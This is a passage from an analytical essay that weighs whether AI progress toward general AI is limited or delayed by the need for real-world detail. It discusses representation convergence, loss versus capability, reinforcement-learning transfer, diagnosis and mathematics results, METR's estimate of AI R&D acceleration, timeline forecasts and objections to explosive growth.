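The Platonic representation hypothesis is the most optimistic view of what scale does to a model's picture of the world. Minyoung Huh and colleagues, who proposed it in 2024, argued that networks are converging on one shared model of reality even when they learn from different kinds of data. A figure in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* places this view at the opposite end from the big world hypothesis on how accurately anyone could simulate the world.

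Their main test used pictures with captions. For each picture, they found which others a vision model represented as most similar, then checked whether a language model also represented the matching captions as similar. Better language models matched the vision models more closely, but the best score was only about 0.16 out of a possible 1.

Rishi Jha and colleagues added evidence for convergence in 2025 with a method that translates one text model's internal representations into another's without any matched examples. This would be impossible if the two had nothing in common. But Fabian Gröger and colleagues reported in 2026 that larger networks score higher on common measures of similarity partly by chance. After they corrected for this, the evidence that whole representations converge largely disappeared, though models' representations still matched in which items were close neighbours.

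Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared the predictions of similar models instead, and found that models ten times larger disagreed 24 to 37 percent less about the next token. Predictions converged as models grew, but the errors the models shared shrank faster than their disagreements. Disagreement therefore makes up a larger share of larger models' remaining error.

These models may also converge without sharing a grasp of reality. Nearly all of them learn from what people chose to photograph and write about, so they could be converging on a human record of the world. And accurate prediction does not guarantee a correct model, as Vafa's planetary network showed.

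The two hypotheses conflict less than they appear to in the figure. Two good road maps of a city agree with each other, but neither shows which streets a delivery van is blocking this morning. Similarly, networks could converge on the same general regularities while remaining far too small to hold the particulars, which an agent would still have to observe.

### Why lower loss is not the same as ability

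OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But this did not predict what GPT-4 would be able to do. In Patel's (2023) *Will scaling work?*, written as a debate between a believer and a sceptic, the sceptic points out that models already beat people at predicting the next word. Nobody thought that those models could do most people's jobs, so being better than people at predicting words must not be enough to do their work.

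One reason is that loss is an average over every token, and most tokens are easy. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on long division, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to zero. The average loss falls by 0.0005, which would be almost invisible on a scaling curve, even though the model has learned to divide correctly. Skills that matter a great deal at work can be this rare in text.

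Under the quantization model, a small drop in average loss may hide a large gain in the number of skills a model has mastered. For the Pythia family of models, Michaud and colleagues measured a scaling exponent of 0.083 without fitting a floor to the loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted a floor, used newer text, and measured 0.19. Even with the higher exponent, a model that had mastered ten times as many skills would have a reducible loss, the part above the floor, only 36 percent lower.

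Small improvements can also have large effects when an agent has to complete many steps in a row, as the arithmetic of long tasks showed. For the same reason, steady progress can look sudden on a test that gives credit only when every step is right.

These effects make loss a poor guide to what a model can do. A small drop in loss may bring a valuable skill, or it may only reflect better guesses about the layout of shopping websites. Researchers have to test the model on tasks to find out which.

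### Where progress has sped up

On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the combined scale that Naam used, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. In its November 11 newsletter, Epoch reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which was above the earlier trend and up from 169 for GPT-6 Astra. About a week later, it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable. These figures show no sign of a plateau.

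In April, Epoch AI studied whether AI progress had sped up by comparing how well eight kinds of curve predicted later results. For the ECI, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests, two lines worked best, one for models that reason at length before answering and one for models that do not. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump, and their line was two to three times as steep. The change coincided with several developments, including heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computing power used for each answer.

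The formula with $N$ and $D$ has no term for either of these. A forecaster in 2023 who extrapolated the loss curve perfectly would have missed the speed-up. So if larger models and more text start to bring smaller returns, that would not by itself mean that ability is improving more slowly. But the speed-up appeared mostly in measures of programming and mathematics, so whether this kind of scaling answers the argument from detail depends largely on whether skills learned on checkable tasks are useful elsewhere.

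### Whether checkable practice carries over

In 2023, Patel's believer predicted that developers could reward a model's rare successes until they became routine, then move on to harder problems. His sceptic replied that nobody had shown that reinforcement learning adds abilities to a model rather than bringing out ones it already had. The believer was right about code and mathematics, but it is still an open question whether reinforcement learning adds abilities in other fields.

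The argument for transfer is that many useful habits apply across subjects. A model that learns from mathematics to break a problem into parts, notice a contradiction and backtrack can do the same with a contract or a budget. Maggie Huan and colleagues found some support for this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). When they trained a model on mathematics problems using reinforcement learning on its own attempts, its results in other subjects also improved. Training the same model to imitate worked solutions instead often made it worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

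The same study also gives the sceptics some support. Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 publicly available models trained to reason, and most of those that had improved at mathematics had gained little in other areas. Zhoujun Cheng and colleagues (2025) found a similar limit in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*. Models improved at mathematics, code and science even when trained on other subjects, but they needed direct training to improve at logic puzzles, simulation and tables. Mathematics, code and science are common in the text that models first learn from, so training on other subjects may have helped models use knowledge they already had. That would not help an agent that lacks the knowledge.

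Yang Yue and colleagues reached a related conclusion in 2025 by giving models many attempts at each problem. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt, but with enough attempts the original models solved more of the problems. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia replied within weeks that much longer training produced solutions the original model never found. The new proofs of 2026 make it hard to believe that reinforcement learning only improves what a model could already do, at least in mathematics.

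All these experiments measured transfer between tidy tasks, since every test had answers that could be marked. The evidence on messier work comes from 2026 and is less controlled. As earlier results showed, models have improved at designing evaluations, realistic legal work and freelance projects. This could be because skills carried over from mathematics and code, or because AI companies started training models directly on legal work and freelance projects, which they have strong commercial reasons to do.

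A cleaner experiment would train a model only on tasks that a program can check, then measure its progress on work with an unclear goal. Developers have little incentive to run it, because they can use expert judgment as a reward. Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI showed one way to do this in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025). They gave each medical or scientific question its own list of what a good answer should contain, had a language model mark answers against the list, and used the marks for reinforcement learning. The method improved answers to medical questions that no program could mark as simply right or wrong. It extends training to any work where someone can say in advance what a good result includes, but the list can omit details that its writer doesn't know matter. A first-time builder listing what a good staircase needs, for example, would probably have left out the guide holes.

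## How far detail limits or delays general AI

A first-time staircase builder can avoid some mistakes by thinking harder. If they know how screws behave in wood, they can work out that a guide hole will keep a screw straight. But nobody can tell which way a particular board bends without looking at it, or how steep the owner wants the stairs without asking.

If acting well depends on knowing the world's details, that limits AI only where it cannot work them out by thinking. A more intelligent system can sometimes infer more of them from data that people already have. Other details require a new observation, an experiment or someone's cooperation, and an agent that thinks a thousand times faster than a person may have to wait just as long for these.

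People often overlook what their own data implies. Biologists first reported the repeated DNA sequences now called CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in 1987, but nobody turned them into a gene-editing tool for another 25 years. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), treats this as a sign that better researchers would have got there sooner. The delay looks more avoidable in hindsight than it was, since nobody showed until 2007 that the sequences help bacteria to fight viruses, and biologists know of many other bacterial mechanisms that never became useful tools. His stronger evidence is that a tiny number of scientists make the major discoveries in biology, often the same people repeatedly, which would be odd if progress depended mainly on luck or on waiting for results.

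Particle physics, by contrast, has plenty of ingenious theories and too little data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do much better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

### Fewer experiments, but not shorter ones

When the data doesn't exist, intelligence affects how many experiments it takes to get it. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely explanations for a disease, and each experiment gives a yes or a no. Testing the explanations one at a time takes about 500 experiments on average. A researcher who can design each experiment to rule out half of the remaining explanations needs only ten, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. No method can guarantee an answer with nine, because nine experiments can distinguish only 512 possibilities. The researcher can also run all ten at once if she numbers the explanations in binary and each experiment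 tests one digit.

Real experiments are noisy and seldom divide the possibilities so neatly. Still, better thinking can save a great deal of time this way without making any single experiment shorter. If a project takes $T_{\text{think}}$ of thinking and $T_{\text{wait}}$ of waiting for results, an agent that thinks $s$ times faster finishes in

$$T = \frac{T_{\text{think}}}{s} + T_{\text{wait}}.$$

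If a project takes six years of thinking and four years of waiting, an agent that thinks a hundred times faster would finish it in four years and three weeks. To finish much sooner, it would have to reduce the waiting.

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". *The AI Cargo Cult* (Kelly, 2017) argues, much as Mukunda does, that nobody can cure cancer just by reading the literature and thinking about it. Kelly accepts that AI will speed up science a good deal, but he argues against the idea that a wave of discoveries will come as soon as a machine is smarter than people.

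Kelly points out that simulation doesn't entirely avoid the wait, because a simulation can run faster than its subject only by leaving something out, and somebody still has to check it against the real thing. Timothy B. Lee, in Understanding AI's *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, adds that a simulation needs a lot of real-world data before it is accurate. He contrasts this with chess, where programs kept improving long after they beat the world champion. A chess program can practise indefinitely because the rules give it a complete world model. To practise running a company in the same way, an AI system would need simulated customers who behave like real ones, and somebody would first have to observe real customers.

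The learned weather models support Lee, because they needed decades of recorded weather. They also show that Kelly goes too far when he writes that "everything real makes a difference to some extent". That may be true of the atmosphere, but not every detail affects what people should decide. A weather model leaves out nearly every fact about the air, and its forecasts still give a town time to evacuate. So the need for real-world data is a reason to expect a delay while enough is collected, and a reason to expect a permanent limit only where nobody can ever collect enough.

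Kelly makes two claims that go beyond delay. He suggests that human intelligence may already be close to the maximum, but he gives no evidence for this, and game-playing programs are a counterexample, at least in their own fields. He also argues that no mind is truly general, because a tool that does everything will perform worse than specialised tools. That supports the uneven reading, but general AI only has to match people, who are not specialised tools either.

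### What limits a very intelligent system

Amodei borrows an idea from economics. An air force that is short of planes gains little from more pilots, and in the same way a world with plenty of intelligence would be held back by whatever else it lacked. He names five such things:

- the speed of the outside world, such as how fast cells grow
- missing data
- complexity, including chaos
- constraints from people, such as the law on clinical trials
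- the laws of physics

Over time, he expects AI to find ways around many of these limits. It might invent a test on cells that replaces a slow experiment on live animals, or improve the trial system. He thinks that roughly one major discovery a year drives more than half of progress in biology, and that many more talented researchers could raise the rate of such discoveries tenfold or more.

On this account, chaos and physics cap what AI can achieve, and the other three factors cause delays that shrink as AI improves. Amodei is describing delays in what AI achieves once "powerful AI" already exists. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for weeks. Accepting all five factors does not yet give a sceptic an argument against general AI, since human scientists face them too.

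### Mathematics and medicine compared

In mathematics, an agent hardly needs the outside world. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was one of the most famous open problems in the subject. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. Understanding AI reported that month that Claude did much of the work on the proof. Alpöge guided the approach until, as he put it, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

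The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. All that detail follows from axioms and definitions that fit in a computer, so a system could generate it by thinking and find out within moments whether a step was wrong. The proof was also highly compressible, since a version that appeared five days later had only 76,000 lines. Mathematics therefore shows how far AI can get when thinking can supply the detail, but not what happens when the detail has to come from elsewhere.

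Medical diagnosis depends on particulars that no axiom implies, such as where a patient travelled last month. In *Building Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft's AI division summarised a study it published in *Science* in October 2026. Its system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system diagnosed 83 percent correctly, compared with 36 percent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80 and 47 percent.

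In this test the system had to decide what to ask, whereas in a written exam it would have been given the relevant facts. Deciding what to ask is close to the ability needed for Salvatier's staircase, and the system did better than the doctors. This is good evidence against the claim that AI can reason only about facts somebody has already selected.

In the test on the hard cases that Microsoft first described in June 2025, however, somebody had already selected some of the details. A language model held each case file and revealed a finding only when asked for it. If the file had no result for a test, the model made up a plausible one. The files came from published cases that doctors had already solved, so they contained the clues that had mattered. A real patient may forget to mention a symptom, lie about drinking, or refuse a biopsy. A doctor may also notice a tremor that she would never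 have thought to ask about, and she has to decide what to do while the patient gets worse and she waits three days for laboratory results.

The hard cases are also a poor test for false alarms, because every patient in them had something seriously and unusually wrong. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 tired patients have a certain rare disease, and a system detects eight of them but wrongly suspects the disease in 5 percent of the patients who don't have it. It would raise about 500 false alarms while finding those eight. The comparison also put the physicians at a disadvantage, since a generalist with a baffling patient would normally call a specialist.

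The issues the study leaves open are mostly about access to information. A system that can choose good questions still needs a patient to answer them, a nurse to examine the patient and a hospital that lets it order tests.

### When slow adoption becomes a delay

Hospitals may take years to grant that access even if the system is ready. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made slow adoption central to their view of AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is a transformative technology like electricity or the internet, not a separate species of mind. They distinguish invention, innovation and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and the tool's spread through law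 firms is diffusion.

This distinction doesn't limit what a model can do. A model that could do all legal work would still have that ability if every law firm ignored it. As an argument about detail, the distinction supports the claim that adoption will be slow, but not that general AI will be capped or delayed.

In 2026 they co-wrote a paper proposing that developers measure an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability has lagged (described in Berkman Klein Center 2026). An agent that is right nine times in ten is much more useful if its failures are always of the same recognisable kind. Narayanan thinks people will keep the work between the tasks. He cites software companies where AI now writes nearly all the code, but which still need engineers and ship products only moderately faster. He expects the same when AI automates nearly all research tasks. This supports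 the uneven reading if the remaining work stays out of AI's reach. But these companies' experience covers only a short period and models that have since improved, so it cannot show that people will keep that work.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a machine learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) said the framework is right unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. Even then, he argued, no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

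Slow adoption would matter much more if AI needed to be in use to improve, and Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that it does. He says that models get good at what they can practise, and that for most jobs the practice material doesn't exist. The internet holds an enormous amount of code, which is the work itself, but only descriptions and advice for closing an investment deal or running for president. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Being able to learn from fewer examples would not help a model much where there are none.

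Reed doesn't think AI companies can simulate the missing material. Drawing on Hayek, he argues that what customers want becomes known only when they choose, so a simulator inside a data centre has nothing to copy. He concludes that AI companies will have to put their models to work throughout the economy, and that automating AI research will not quickly produce superintelligence in other fields. Models would instead get better at whatever their developers measure. His title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

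This argument explains how slow adoption could delay general AI itself, and it is the best case for a delay that anyone has made. But it overstates the need for practice in each job. Language models answer medical and legal questions that nobody specifically trained them on, and their progress on realistic legal work suggests that they can learn more from descriptions than Reed thinks. People also learn a new job from far fewer examples than he seems to think necessary. A system that learned as efficiently could start a job badly, like any new employee, and improve by doing it.

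Reed replies that nobody could tell which learning method is best without testing the methods on varied, real problems. But AI companies already have such problems, because they employ lawyers, accountants and sales staff and have customers who will try a new product. The need for deployment probably delays general AI by less than the time most firms take to adopt a technology, because a few cooperative firms in each industry could supply much of the practice.

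### How far AI could exceed human experts

Even a system with plenty of practice learns little from it without feedback. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Kaj Sotala bases his analysis on research into human experts, who mostly recognise situations instead of reasoning through every option. One of his examples is a fire officer whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire. The water had little effect, and the room was too hot and too quiet for a blaze that size. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor then collapsed because the fire was in a basement he didn't know existed.

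The officer lacked the most important fact about the house, but he sensed from experience that something was wrong. People develop such expertise only where they find out how well they did. Sotala cites a 1992 survey by the psychologist James Shanteau, which lists weather forecasters, test pilots, chess masters and accountants among the experts who perform well, and clinical psychologists, parole officers, court judges and stockbrokers among those who perform badly. In some fields with poor feedback, experienced people are hardly better than novices.

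Slow and noisy feedback makes a job hard for AI to learn, but it has also kept people from becoming good at it. General AI has to do the work at least as well as people, so it has less to match in these fields. This weakens the argument from detail where it seems strongest. There may also be a lot of room for improvement above the human level. Sotala concludes that AI could become substantially better than people at recognising patterns and simulating what might happen.

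A system could also gather experience faster than any person. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day, 220 days a year, will see 176,000 in a 40-year career. If 10,000 copies of a model each saw 20 patients a day, they would see 200,000 on their first day. Amodei imagines millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed.

The benefits are smaller than one would expect from these numbers. It may take months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, however many copies there are. Hospitals would have to let the copies pool their records, and the model would need a way to learn from them. Copies also share blind spots, as the agents running Anthropic's shop did, so a million of them may overlook the same symptom. Pooled experience helps most with facts that hold in many places and hardly helps with what is unique to one patient.

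### Whether AI research is a detailed kind of work

If AI research needs little outside detail, AI could become very good at it first, and then use that skill to overcome its weaknesses elsewhere. Much of the research does seem to need little, because the materials are code and text, every experiment runs on the company's own computers, and a program can measure most results.

Some AI research is less tidy. Kelly argued in 2017 that inventing better minds would take experiments and trial and error, and the largest training runs do take months and cost a great deal. Researchers have to choose which ideas get computing power, often before anyone can tell whether a result on a small model will hold for a large one. In OpenAI's data, agents did much better at monitoring training runs than at writing code to serve finished models. So AI research involves more detail than mathematics but much less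 than medicine or management.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research. A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. They ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives the range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace and stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

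Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. The finding therefore strongly supports the view that AI can speed up AI research, but it is weak evidence that AI is getting better at messy work equally fast.

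It nevertheless changed some forecasts a great deal. In August, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, reported that its expectations had hardly moved (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). At the time, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most bullish forecaster, gave a 50 percent chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. This is roughly a system that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers if it could not have both. By November 10, all the group's forecasters thought such a system would probably arrive in 2027 (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

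The group reads METR's report as implying that AI has progressed 1.7 times faster. Under even the group's most aggressive model, the chance of this by November was less than 4 percent. Depending on the method of extrapolation, the superhuman researcher would arrive between February 2027 and the middle of 2028.

The group's record is a reason for some caution. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as in their scenario, though they later revised that figure to about 75 percent. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with earlier forecasts and found that expert forecasters, AI researchers and the public had all expected less progress than occurred.

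A bigger reason for doubt is that the extrapolations mainly predict when AI will be able to do AI research. The forecast about all white-collar work holds only if that skill, or the faster progress it brings, also carries over to jobs full of local and unwritten facts. The argument from detail is an argument against this step, and METR's report has little evidence on it.

### Objections to explosive growth

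Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on how much each improvement speeds up research and how much harder it makes the next one. Suppose each improvement makes research 30 percent faster. If the next improvement requires 20 percent more work, it takes 92 percent as long as the last one (1.2/1.3), and progress accelerates. If it requires 40 percent more work, it takes 108 percent as long, and progress slows even though AI keeps improving.

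The philosopher David Thorstad expects AI progress to slow eventually. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues that claims of sustained explosive growth need extraordinary evidence, and he gives several reasons to doubt that they have it.

Good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. A single bottleneck can also slow a whole process. If nine tenths of the work becomes instantaneous and the rest doesn't change, the process becomes only ten times faster. Energy, factories and the size of atoms set physical limits. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains on measures such as chess ratings.

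METR's finding doesn't refute him. He had already answered a similar argument by pointing out that fast growth at one moment is weak evidence that the growth will last. His example was the world's population, which grew faster and faster for much of the 20th century before its growth slowed. The same answer applies to METR's finding, because a doubled pace over about a year is also growth at one moment.

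But Thorstad's conclusion concerns machines far beyond human intelligence, and he grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach the human level. He also concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously hinder research that goes only "a hop, skip or jump beyond current knowledge", and general AI might need no more than that. Someone can therefore agree with him that there will be no intelligence explosion and still expect general AI soon.

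The most useful thing automated researchers could find would be a better way for models to learn on the job. It would reduce, but not eliminate, the practice that Reed considers necessary. A model that learned as quickly as a person would still need weeks at a firm to find out which customers pay late, but every copy working there would then have that information.
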